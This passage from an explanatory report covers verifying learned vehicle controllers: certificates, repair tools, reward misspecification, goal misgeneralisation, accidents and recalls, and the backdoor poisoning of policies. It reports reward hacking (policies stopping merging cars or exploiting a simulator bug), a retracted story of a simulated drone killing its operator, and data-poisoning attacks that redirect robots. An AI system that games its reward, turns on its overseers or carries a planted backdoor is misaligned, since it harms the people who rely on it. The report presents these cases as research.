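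Both research groups state that their proofs hold only for the control loop in which a learned model generates the camera images. As with any simulator, the real car might still fail where the simulated one succeeds. This can happen even if generated images closely match recorded ones on average, because one badly drawn obstacle hardly changes the average. Matched runs with the model and a physical camera could put a bound on such failures, but neither group has done them yet. Both used images from simulators for training and testing.

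## Can it be proved that the system reaches its goal?

Reachability analysis can prove arrival only within a fixed time, so it can't cover a trip of unknown length. An older method from control engineering is to look for a certificate, a function that assigns each state a number, which must change in a known direction at every step. If the number keeps falling and can reach its minimum only at the goal, the system has to approach the goal. Because the verifier checks a single step from every state in a region, rather than following trajectories, the conclusion has no time limit.

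### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V behaves like a store of energy that the system keeps losing. It must satisfy three conditions:

V(x) = 0 at the goal

V(x) > 0 at every other state

V(x(t+1)) < V(x(t)) at every state except the goal

Take the one-variable system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) again, with the policy u(t) = −0.5x(t) and the goal x = 0. Let V(x) = x². Each step halves x, so

V(x(t+1)) = (0.5x(t))² = 0.25V(x(t))

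V falls to a quarter of its value at every step. A system that starts at x = 1 is within 0.01 of the goal after seven steps. Li and colleagues require this kind of proportional drop in their tutorial on α,β-CROWN: V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t)). In the example, κ is 0.75. For a plant that moves continuously, V's rate of change must be negative instead.

Most vehicles can reach the goal only from some states. A weak motor, for example, cannot lift a pendulum from every position. Engineers therefore look for a level ρ such that the conditions hold wherever V is below ρ. A trajectory that starts in this region cannot leave it, because V would have to rise. All of these states therefore belong to the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system ends up at the goal.

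### When the vehicle differs from the model

Suppose that wind shifts the state by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step. Then

|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(t)| + 0.1

The part of the distance beyond 0.2 halves at every step, so in the long run the state stays within 0.2 of the goal. A steady wind from one side would hold it at 0.2. The proof therefore shows that the state reaches a neighbourhood of the goal, not the goal itself. The tutorial's general version lets a disturbance add at most ν to V at each step, which gives a long-run limit of ν/κ on V. With V = |x|, κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, this is again 0.2.

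A wrong plant model can do much more damage. If the real actuator is five times as strong as the modelled one, a command of −0.5x moves the system by −2.5x, and

x(t+1) = x(t) − 2.5x(t) = −1.5x(t)

V now grows by a factor of 2.25 at each step. An initial error of one centimetre switches sides at every step and reaches 58 centimetres after ten. The proof was correct for the plant it assumed, which had a weaker actuator.

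Engineers can prove the condition for a range of plants instead. If the actuator has k times its modelled strength, the next state is (1 − 0.5k)x, and V falls for every k between 0 and 4. If the strength is known to be within 50 percent of the model, they can prove that V drops to at most 56 percent of its value at each step. That range has to come from measurements of the real vehicle. The proof also covers only the kinds of error that the engineers included. With k = 3, for example, the distance to the goal still halves at every step, but the system diverges if the actuator also responds one step late.

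### Barrier functions and supermartingales

A barrier function h proves safety without proving arrival. It is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. In the continuous-time version that Li and colleagues use, it must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

for some α > 0 throughout the safe region. So h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at the boundary it cannot fall at all. If h is the distance to a wall and α is 1 per second, a vehicle two metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and one ten centimetres away at up to 0.1. Engineers can use barrier functions as live filters on a policy's commands as well.

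Some disturbances have no firm upper limit, and then the best available guarantee is a probability. A reach-avoid supermartingale provides one. The name comes from probability theory, where a supermartingale is a quantity that is never expected to rise. The function V must be nowhere negative, and must satisfy

V ≤ 1 at every starting state

V ≥ β at every forbidden state

expected next V ≤ V − ε, until the system reaches the goal or V reaches β

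where β is greater than 1 and ε is positive. The system then reaches the goal without entering a forbidden state with probability at least 1 − 1/β. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in β chance of ever holding β coins, and the same argument limits the chance that V climbs to β. Nor can the system wander forever, because V would have to keep falling on average without ever going below zero. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) works with a continuous-time certificate that gives the same bound.

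For example, a robot moves along a row of marks on the floor. Its goal is mark 0, there is a drop at mark 10, and it starts at mark 3. Each step takes it one mark closer to the goal with probability 0.8 and one mark further away with probability 0.2. Let V = 2^(x−3), which is 1 at the start and 128 at the drop. On average, the next value is

0.8 × ½V + 0.2 × 2V = 0.8V

The certificate proves that the robot arrives safely with probability at least 1 − 1/128, or about 99.2 percent. The exact probability is 99.994 percent, so the bound is valid but conservative.

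### Training a policy together with its certificate

Nobody can write down a Lyapunov function for a typical neural policy by hand, so researchers train a second network to serve as V. Training alone cannot finish the job, because it works on a finite sample and the conditions must hold at every state in the region. A learner and a verifier therefore take turns:

1. The learner adjusts the policy and V until the conditions hold at all the sampled states.
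2. The verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the training data and starts again. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.

Suppose a policy for the one-variable system gives u = +0.1 at x = 0.8 when it should steer back toward 0. The next state is 0.9, and V = x² rises from 0.64 to 0.81. The verifier reports x = 0.8, and the learner adds the increase of 0.17 to its loss. It can reduce the loss by changing the policy, V or both.

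In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together, using a solver to find violations of the Lyapunov conditions. *VeRecycle* (2025) traces the counterexample-guided method for systems with random disturbances to work by Žikelić and colleagues (2023), among others. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) criticises an earlier joint-training method because its certificate doesn't change with time and so can require a large network, but verifiers can handle only simple networks.

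Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found a more basic fault in the 2019 method, which is that it does not ensure that the policy's action at the goal keeps the system there. A system placed exactly on its goal could therefore drift away, so the guarantee of convergence is unsound. Their own policy has a built-in correction that ensures the right output at the goal, whatever the policy's parameters.

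They also added a preliminary training stage that trains V to approach 1 at the edge of the region of attraction and samples states on both sides of that edge. Random sampling would mostly miss the region, which for a cart-pole filled less than 1 percent of the final training box. Counterexamples help to refine a policy that almost works, but when a policy works badly, they accumulate faster than the learner can remove them. On the cart-pole, counterexample training without the preliminary stage never produced a working controller.

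Another option is to train directly on the verifier's bounds, penalising the policy wherever the verifier cannot yet prove the condition. Li and colleagues report in their tutorial that a drone controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### How large a system can be certified

The 2025 experiments show how quickly the difficulty rises with the number of state variables:

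| System | State variables | Volume of the region | Strongest result | Proof time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small tasks, including a pendulum and path tracking | 2 | 58 to 2,947 | Arrival proved | 3 to 4 seconds each |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 306 | Arrival proved | 21 hours |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 6.6 million | Proved never to leave a smaller region; no violation of the arrival conditions found | 58 hours |
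| Ducted fan | 6 | 43,000 | No violation found | – |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 1.2 billion | All simulated flights arrived | – |

The volumes are products of quantities in different physical units, so they can be compared only for the same system. For the cart-pole, the certified region was about 330 times as large as the best earlier one. The team's most striking result was a region 150,000 times as large as before for the six-variable drone, but it had no proof that the drone would reach its goal.

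Even the proofs marked "arrival" show only that the system gets very close to the goal. V is not exactly zero at the goal, so small violations of the condition near it are unavoidable. Li and colleagues instead prove that every trajectory from the outer region enters a small inner region in finite time and stays there. For the six-variable drone, they could check the condition only in a very thin band around one level of V. This proves that the drone cannot cross the band outward, but it does not rule out the drone circling forever in the region the band encloses.

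Only statistical evidence supports the claim that the twelve-variable drone reaches its goal. More than a million simulated flights from random starting states all converged. By the rule of three, at most about three in a million such flights would fail, at 95 percent confidence. A longer search still often found states where V did not fall as it should. V therefore can't serve as a certificate, although those states don't show that any flight would fail.

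Verification software has improved a great deal. On the two-variable tasks, the extended α,β-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal, the solver that most earlier work used, and dReal returned no result on the cart-pole. But newer certified examples are often still small. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal to certify a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, a task with three state variables. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes high-dimensional systems as a significant remaining challenge for both generating training data and verification.

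### Checking a network against a proven strategy

For some machines, people have already proved which actions are safe, and that proof can be reused for a neural network controller. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) does this with a method called VerSAILLE. The method starts from a control envelope, which lists the permitted actions in each state. A proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control physical motion, shows that the system stays safe forever if it takes only permitted actions. VerSAILLE then converts the envelope into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs.

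A robot that approaches a wall shows why this is enough. It is p metres away and can change its speed v every T seconds. The envelope permits any speed with

0 ≤ v ≤ p/T

After T seconds, the distance is p − Tv, which cannot be negative. So if the robot has not hit the wall by one decision, it will not have hit it by the next, however many decisions it makes. The verifier only has to show that the network's speed lies between 0 and p/T for every p ≥ 0, because the envelope's proof already covers the motion. As with a barrier function, this proves that the robot stays safe, but not that it reaches its goal.

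In the cruise-control example, the envelope always permits full braking. It permits other accelerations only if full braking afterwards would still prevent a crash. A car that is closing at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to match the speed of the car ahead. The tool took between 47 and 300 seconds to verify a network or list all its failures. The result holds for any length of time, whereas CORA's proof covered five seconds. However, the result assumes that the car ahead drives at constant speed, while in CORA's benchmark that car brakes suddenly.

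Teuber and colleagues also checked eight of the nine VerticalCAS networks for encounters with an intruder in level flight. They proved two safe in about 20 minutes each, excluding "clear of conflict" advice. The other six were unsafe, and the tool listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of failure for each. In one failure, a network advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, even the two safe networks had failures. In another test, an airship controller did very well on average, but verification showed that rare gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

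The largest networks in these tests had 270 neurons. The method also needs an envelope that somebody has already proved safe. Such envelopes exist for several kinds of vehicle, but nobody can write one for driving sensibly through a city.

### Rounding errors and inexact actuators

VerSAILLE's original proofs assume exact arithmetic and perfect sensors and actuators. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that this assumption can hide a serious weakness in the envelope. If a robot can only move toward a wall and its speed is always slightly too high, it eventually hits the wall. Braking earlier doesn't prevent this, because the small errors keep adding up, but letting the robot reverse does.

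They treat the problem as a game in which the controller chooses an action and an opponent then adds the worst error within a stated limit. An envelope is robust if at least one permitted action in each state survives every such error. The network passes if the action it actually chooses always survives. If the speed can be up to δ too high, the robot needs a speed with

p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0

At p = 0 this requires a negative speed, so a robot that cannot reverse has no safe action.

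The cruise-control envelope in the original work failed this test because it allowed the car into states where only full braking at exactly the modelled strength would prevent a crash. The team revised the envelope, proved it robust and verified the same network against it in 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for the idealised version. A separate tool then generated a version of the network for a chip, with rounding errors small enough to stay within the proven limit. This closes much of the gap between a proof that assumes exact arithmetic and a program that rounds, and the same margin can cover actuator errors. The proof still depends on a correct limit, and an actuator five times as strong as modelled would exceed any limit set for ordinary inaccuracy.

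### Repairing a controller that fails verification

A failed verification shows where a trajectory might become unsafe, but the mistake may lie several steps earlier. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is still accelerating 30 metres from a wall, blocking the accelerator there is too late to prevent a collision. Retraining can fix such a mistake but may also change the policy's behaviour elsewhere.

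*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a tool that repairs only the decisions that could lead to a failure. It works on controllers that divide the states into cells and choose one action for each cell. ReachECO computes the reachable set forward until a possible failure appears, then looks for a different action that avoids it. If no such action exists, it goes back a step and searches for a sequence that stays safe one step longer. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one set of actions that satisfies them all. ReachECO then resumes verification from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

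Kresse and colleagues used ReachECO to repair five cruise-control policies and proved all of them safe for unlimited time. When they supplied the states in which a crash is already unavoidable, ReachECO took about two seconds and changed about 8 percent of the cells. It took 19 seconds when it also had to compute those states. Alternating between verification and retraining took 25 seconds and changed 97 percent of the cells.

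In another test, a controller for a small car had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification found a possible failure after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and certified the result in 42 seconds. The original fault may have been real but rare enough for the simulations to miss, or it may have been an effect of over-approximation. The repair is worthwhile in either case because it changes so few cells.

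The method applies to a special kind of controller that runs as a digital circuit, and the test systems had few state variables. Its certificate covers safety and treats a vehicle as safe once it has reached the goal. The certificate does not require the vehicle to get there, so an engineer who repairs a policy this way must check separately that the vehicle reaches the goal.

### Arrival and correct identification

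All these proofs need a goal that is a region of the modelled state, such as a position within ten centimetres of a charging point at known coordinates. If a camera chooses the goal, the proof says nothing about whether it chose correctly. Suppose that a delivery robot has to park in a particular loading bay, and its camera places that bay at position g. The robot steers with u = −0.5(x − g), and its Lyapunov function is

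V(x) = (x − g)²

V falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step, for every value of g. If the camera has picked the neighbouring bay three metres away, the robot parks there just as precisely, and every condition of the proof still holds. If the camera switches between the two bays at every step, V can increase at each switch. The robot then eventually moves back and forth between points one and two metres from the first bay and reaches neither bay.

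Engineers can include a small measurement error in the proof. If the camera finds the correct bay but misplaces it by up to ten centimetres, the robot parks within ten centimetres of the right position. The error has no such limit if the camera confuses one bay with another, and a verifier cannot easily rule out that confusion without a formula for the right images.

The same applies to a weapon. A certificate could at most show that the weapon reaches the object its sensors selected. Evidence that the sensors recognize the intended target comes mainly from testing under realistic conditions. The claim that the weapon reaches its intended target can be no stronger than the weaker of these two results. If a robot has a proven 99.9 percent chance of reaching whichever bay its camera selects, and the camera selects the right one 97 percent of the time, the robot's chance of reaching the right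 bay is only guaranteed to be at least about 96.9 percent. Proving that the robot always reaches the selected bay would raise that guarantee only to 97 percent.

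## What happens when the training objective or the design is wrong?

A policy can pass every test and proof described so far and still do the wrong thing, because testers and verifiers compare it with a written objective. Developers can get that objective or the training wrong by accident. They may leave something important out of the reward, or train in a setting where an irrelevant cue always coincides with the goal. A policy that imitates an expert may learn to respond to an effect of the expert's action instead of what caused the action. The vehicle may also meet conditions that training never included. Deliberate tampering can produce similar behaviour.

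### A reward that leaves something out

The lane keeper's reward, −e² − 0.1δ², has no term for progress, so a car parked in the middle of the lane with its wheels straight earns the highest possible reward, zero. A developer would soon notice and add points for distance, but would then have to choose how many points to deduct for a crash.

Suppose the policy earns one point per kilometre and loses 3 points for a crash, which ends the trip. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 5 − 3 = 2 and a car that stays parked scores 0, so training favours the crash over staying parked. With a penalty of 10 points, the car that crashes halfway scores less than the parked car, but driving still scores better than parking for any policy that averages more than 10 kilometres between crashes. With a penalty of P points, the break-even distance is P kilometres. A developer who wants a million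 kilometres between crashes therefore needs a penalty of a million points.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied both checks to published research. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and could calculate the scores for nine. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have scored driving above parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. These were research projects, and one was a racing game, so the result doesn't describe cars on sale.

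A small crash penalty is useful early in training, when the policy crashes constantly and a realistic penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty to its realistic value as the driving improves.

Knox and colleagues also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a style of driving rather than its results. One penalised lane changes, which also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Such terms are still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists deviation from the lane centre among the most frequently used, along with speed control and collision penalties. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. This probably removes obvious faults in the situations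 the teams tried, but its effects in other situations are unknown.

### Higher scores, worse results

A better learning algorithm can make a faulty reward more harmful. Suppose nine cars are on a motorway and a tenth is on the slip road, and the reward is the average speed of all ten. If the tenth car merges, everyone slows to 25 metres per second, which is then the average. If it stops and never merges, its passenger never arrives, but the reward is higher because the other nine cars continue at 30 and the average is 27.

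Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, observed the effects of a faulty reward in a traffic simulator. Small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging cars, which raised the average speed but greatly lengthened the average journey. The change came suddenly as the networks grew, so results from smaller networks were little help in predicting it. The study tested nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks. Five led to worse results on the intended objective, and four produced a sudden change of this kind.

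Longer training could also do harm. In a flying game whose reward put too little weight on smooth movement, the true score at first rose with the training score and then fell. Some policies in the same game exploited a simulator bug that held the plane at the start of the level while time ran on, which earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes such flaws in the training environment from flaws in the reward, because developers usually fix the environment by repairing the simulator and the reward by changing what earns points.

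More recent driving research also shows scores and collisions rising together. In *CRRL* (2026), a study of how automated cars recover from trouble, adding causal methods raised the net reward by 58 to 92 points in three scenarios, while collisions increased by 5 to 32 percent. The study treats the gain in forward progress as offsetting the collisions, though passengers might weigh the two differently.

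One might expect trouble only if the reward bears little relation to the real goal. But in most of Pan and colleagues' cases the two were positively correlated. The correlation holds for the situations in which somebody measured it, and training can move the policy into others. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, put a limit on the damage. Let r be the correlation between the training reward and the true reward, measured while an existing reference policy is in control. A new policy improves the true reward by at least

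r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(D − P²)

P is how far the new policy's average training reward exceeds the reference policy's, and D measures how much its states and actions differ from the reference policy's. Rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy. With r = 0.8, P = 1 and D = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2. With D = 5, the formula gives −0.4, so the new policy may be worse than the reference policy despite its higher training reward. If the new policy enters situations that the reference policy never did, there is no guarantee.

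Comparing a new policy with a trusted one can expose some of these failures. Pan and colleagues measured how much a suspect policy's actions differed from those of a smaller network that people had checked. They tested how often this measure ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and every version of the method scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tasks.

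### A cue that matched the goal only in training

Even a perfect reward can leave the goal ambiguous. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to drive to a charger at position c, and throughout training the charger stands at the 10-metre mark. Two possible policies are

u = 0.5(c − x)

u = 0.5(10 − x)

With c = 10, the two policies give the same command at every position x, so they earn the same reward and further training cannot favour one over the other. If somebody moves the charger to the 4-metre mark, the second policy drives past it and stops at 10 metres. A proof that it reaches the 10-metre mark would still hold, as with the delivery robot that parked in the wrong bay.

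*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the policy generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skill in new conditions but uses it to reach the wrong goal.

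Either "go right" or "go to the end wall" would explain this behaviour, so the team made the wall permeable to test which the policy had learned. The policy ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports "go right". A second network, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The two networks had learned different cues even though they were trained together on the same reward.

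The failure did not come from too little training. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard policy on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin on the right, and that policy misgeneralised too.

### Whether wider training removes the ambiguity

Varying the coin's position during training is an obvious fix, and it works well in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study that repeated the experiment, found that the policy could find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level.

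Results were less encouraging in a maze game where the policy had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues instead trained policies with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, performance improved as the region grew, but the policies kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

Developers also have to know which cue to vary. In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line, placed at random. In testing, the policy could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Training had varied the target's position but not its colour or shape, so nothing in training showed which of those two mattered. A third game rewarded opening chests, each of which needed a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting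 every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the policy still went out of its way to collect keys it did not need.

*CoinRun* tested a different remedy, an algorithm that kept learning on the new levels without access to the reward there. It reports that the resulting policy went for the coin, but the method still requires experience of the new conditions.

Wider training therefore seems a good remedy for ambiguities that somebody has identified, but it is much less effective against those nobody has thought of, because training data seldom happens to include cases that resolve them. If a misleading cue and the true goal call for different actions in only one drive in a million, a set of 100,000 recorded drives has about a 10 percent chance of containing an example.

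### Copying an effect as if it were a cause

Imitation learning has a related weakness. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light, which comes on when the driver brakes. The network can match the recordings closely by braking whenever the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

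A high accuracy score can be misleading. Suppose the driver brakes for two seconds in every 40, and the network makes ten decisions a second. A network that follows the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong twice in 400 decisions, once when braking should begin and once when it should end, so it is 99.5 percent accurate. A network that bases its decisions on the road but errs in 1 percent of them scores lower, at 99 percent. But when the first network drives by itself, the light is off at the start and comes on only if the network brakes, so the network never brakes.

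De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in a realistic driving game. Two networks had the same design, but one also received the car's recent path, which reveals the driver's past actions:

| Measure | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
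| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55, so their exact ratio means little. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the video game Pong when they printed the previous action on the screen. The network given this information had a lower error on recordings but scored fewer points in play.

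The proposed remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then let it act with different subsets and keep the inputs that lead to good results. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, so the method estimates the value of each input separately. On two simple control tasks, it found the right inputs within tens of trial runs. The method can also ask an expert what to do in selected situations. Either way, it needs more than recordings of an expert. It had been tested only in games and simple simulations, and a trial run on a real road could cause a collision.

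### Conditions that training never covered

Sometimes the reward is right and no misleading cue is involved, but the world has changed. Engineers call this distribution shift. Suppose a policy has trained only on dry roads, where the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and has learned to start braking 30 metres before an obstacle at a speed of 20 metres per second. It needs 25 metres to stop, so it always succeeds. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres. After 30 metres it is still travelling at

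√(20² − 2 × 4 × 30) ≈ 12.6 metres per second

or about 46 kilometres an hour. Since training contained no wet roads, this outcome never cost the policy a point. The camera image of a wet road is unfamiliar as well, and the training data do not determine how the network responds to it.

In unfamiliar conditions, a policy may become incompetent, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues compared these two failures in a simple grid, using a statistical test of whether a path looked like an attempt to reach some goal. A policy that had memorised a single route got stuck when its starting point moved, and its estimated probability of being goal-directed was 7 percent. The estimate was 99.99 percent for a policy that went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, the same as for one that went to the right place. An observer who looks only for erratic movement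 would therefore miss the second kind of failure. Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs are a partial defence.

### The Tempe accident

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), as quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, the automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

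The pedestrian was not at a crossing, and the system's design did not account for people who cross elsewhere. Smart Cities Dive reports that this is why the software did not predict that she would cross. Its label for her also kept changing. According to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each change reset the tracking. A program needs at least two positions to calculate a speed, so discarding the earlier ones hid her movement into the car's path.

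*Blind Spot* adds that Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. When the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, at about 40 miles an hour, the car began only a gradual slowdown. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would stop a car from that speed in 23 metres. The car was about 100 metres away when its sensors first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, but it had covered most of that distance by the time the system reacted.

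The classifier that labelled her was probably a learned network, as is usual for that task. The tracking reset, the missing provision for people outside crossings and the disabled brakes were choices by Uber's engineers. Training the classifier better would not have been enough, because the software would still not have predicted that a correctly labelled pedestrian outside a crossing would cross the road. A proof that the software met its specification would also have missed this problem, because the specification itself made no provision for such pedestrians.

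The human safeguards also failed. Fortune (2019) reports that the safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device, that less than five months earlier Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one, and that its self-driving unit had no standalone safety division. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

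### Driverless recalls in 2025 and 2026

Recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, document more recent design faults. Waymo's pause in motorway driving in May 2026 led to one such report. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed.

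In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. The company restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. The improvement evidently did not prevent another form of the problem on 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributed this to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

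The remedy was new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows down when the car may be in one. Waymo also made operational changes to keep cars out of planned zones. All the affected vehicles had the software by 29 June. Waymo left the report's separate field for the cause blank and did not say which components were learned. "Failing to recognise" and "inappropriately prioritising" suggest faults in perception and planning respectively, but either component could be a neural network or hand-written code.

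In another case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car had detected the water, so the fault lay in its response. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the report. Here too, Waymo did not identify the learned components.

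Two recalls from 2025 also involved situations that are rare in ordinary driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for school buses but sometimes moved off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes collisions with chains and gates, none of which injured anyone.

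### Hand-written rules in the Patriot system

Software with no learned components can also have the wrong objectives. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British military inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Engineers had written the classification criteria to cover many such missiles in use around the world, and the inquiry judged the criteria much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The aircraft's friend-or-foe identification had also failed, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

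Broad criteria are especially dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. If a rule misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000 and 40,000 friendly flights pass the battery, it produces about four false alarms, even if the enemy fires no missiles of that kind. A test that counts only the enemy missiles the rule catches would not reveal these false alarms. Investigators could read the Patriot's written criteria and see why they were too broad, but a learned classifier with the same fault would have no such list to read.

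### The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator

A widely repeated story about a weapon with a faulty reward turned out not to describe a real test. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defences. As DroneXL (2023) first reported the story, the drone lost points when a human operator sometimes refused permission to attack, so it killed the operator.

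The Air Force denied the story (Lowry, 2023, *US Air Force denies AI drone 'killed' operator in simulation*). Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he had misspoken. According to The War Zone, he called the simulation a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Gizmodo quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment", though he added that the outcome was plausible.

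The imagined reward has a recognisable fault, since it gives points for destroyed targets and none for obeying the operator. But nobody ran the simulation, so the story cannot show whether training would produce such a policy or how often.

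## How can manipulated training data redirect a policy?

The dashboard light that misled the imitation-learning network was in the recordings by accident, but someone with access to the training data can plant a misleading cue deliberately. Poisoning means altering training data so that the trained system behaves differently. Its best-studied form creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The policy drives normally the rest of the time, so its developer has little reason to suspect anything.

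### What an intruder can change

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a description of what an attacker can access, knows and wants. An attack that works under one threat model may be impossible under another, so its success rate means little without the threat model.

Recorded data is the most obvious entry point for an attacker. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists adding, deleting and altering records, and notes that an intruder could intercept the data while vehicles are collecting it. In imitation learning, an intruder may be able to change the observations, the expert's recorded actions or both. Reinforcement learning also exposes the rewards and the simulator.

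Developers often take a network that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller amount of their own data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined how people obtained such networks and found that an attacker could often have substituted a tampered one. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk for robots, whose fine-tuned policies can inherit a backdoor from the original network. An attacker may not need access to the training data. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) demonstrated one attack through a software component used in training and another that edits the finished parameters directly, though only on Atari video games. Inspecting the data would not reveal either attack. Each later update gives an attacker another chance to use any of these methods.

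Attackers also differ in what they want. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in robot policies, describes three attacks on a simulated robot that has to put two groceries in a basket. In the first, the trigger makes the robot move away from the groceries, so the task fails. In the second, the gripper opens at the wrong moment. In the third, the robot picks up and carries a different object, and its movements still look competent. Only the third attack fully redirects the robot, by giving it another goal. Most experiments on vehicles have tested the simpler case in which a trigger produces one chosen action, such as accelerating.

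A backdoor planted by poisoning changes the policy itself before anyone uses it, although the attacker must still present the trigger later. Adversarial inputs and false position signals instead work through the sensors and exploit the policy as its developer built it. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial inputs to bugs in an honest network. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if those bugs are fixed, because networks are supposed to recognise particular features and respond to them specially.

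### Why normal driving is unaffected
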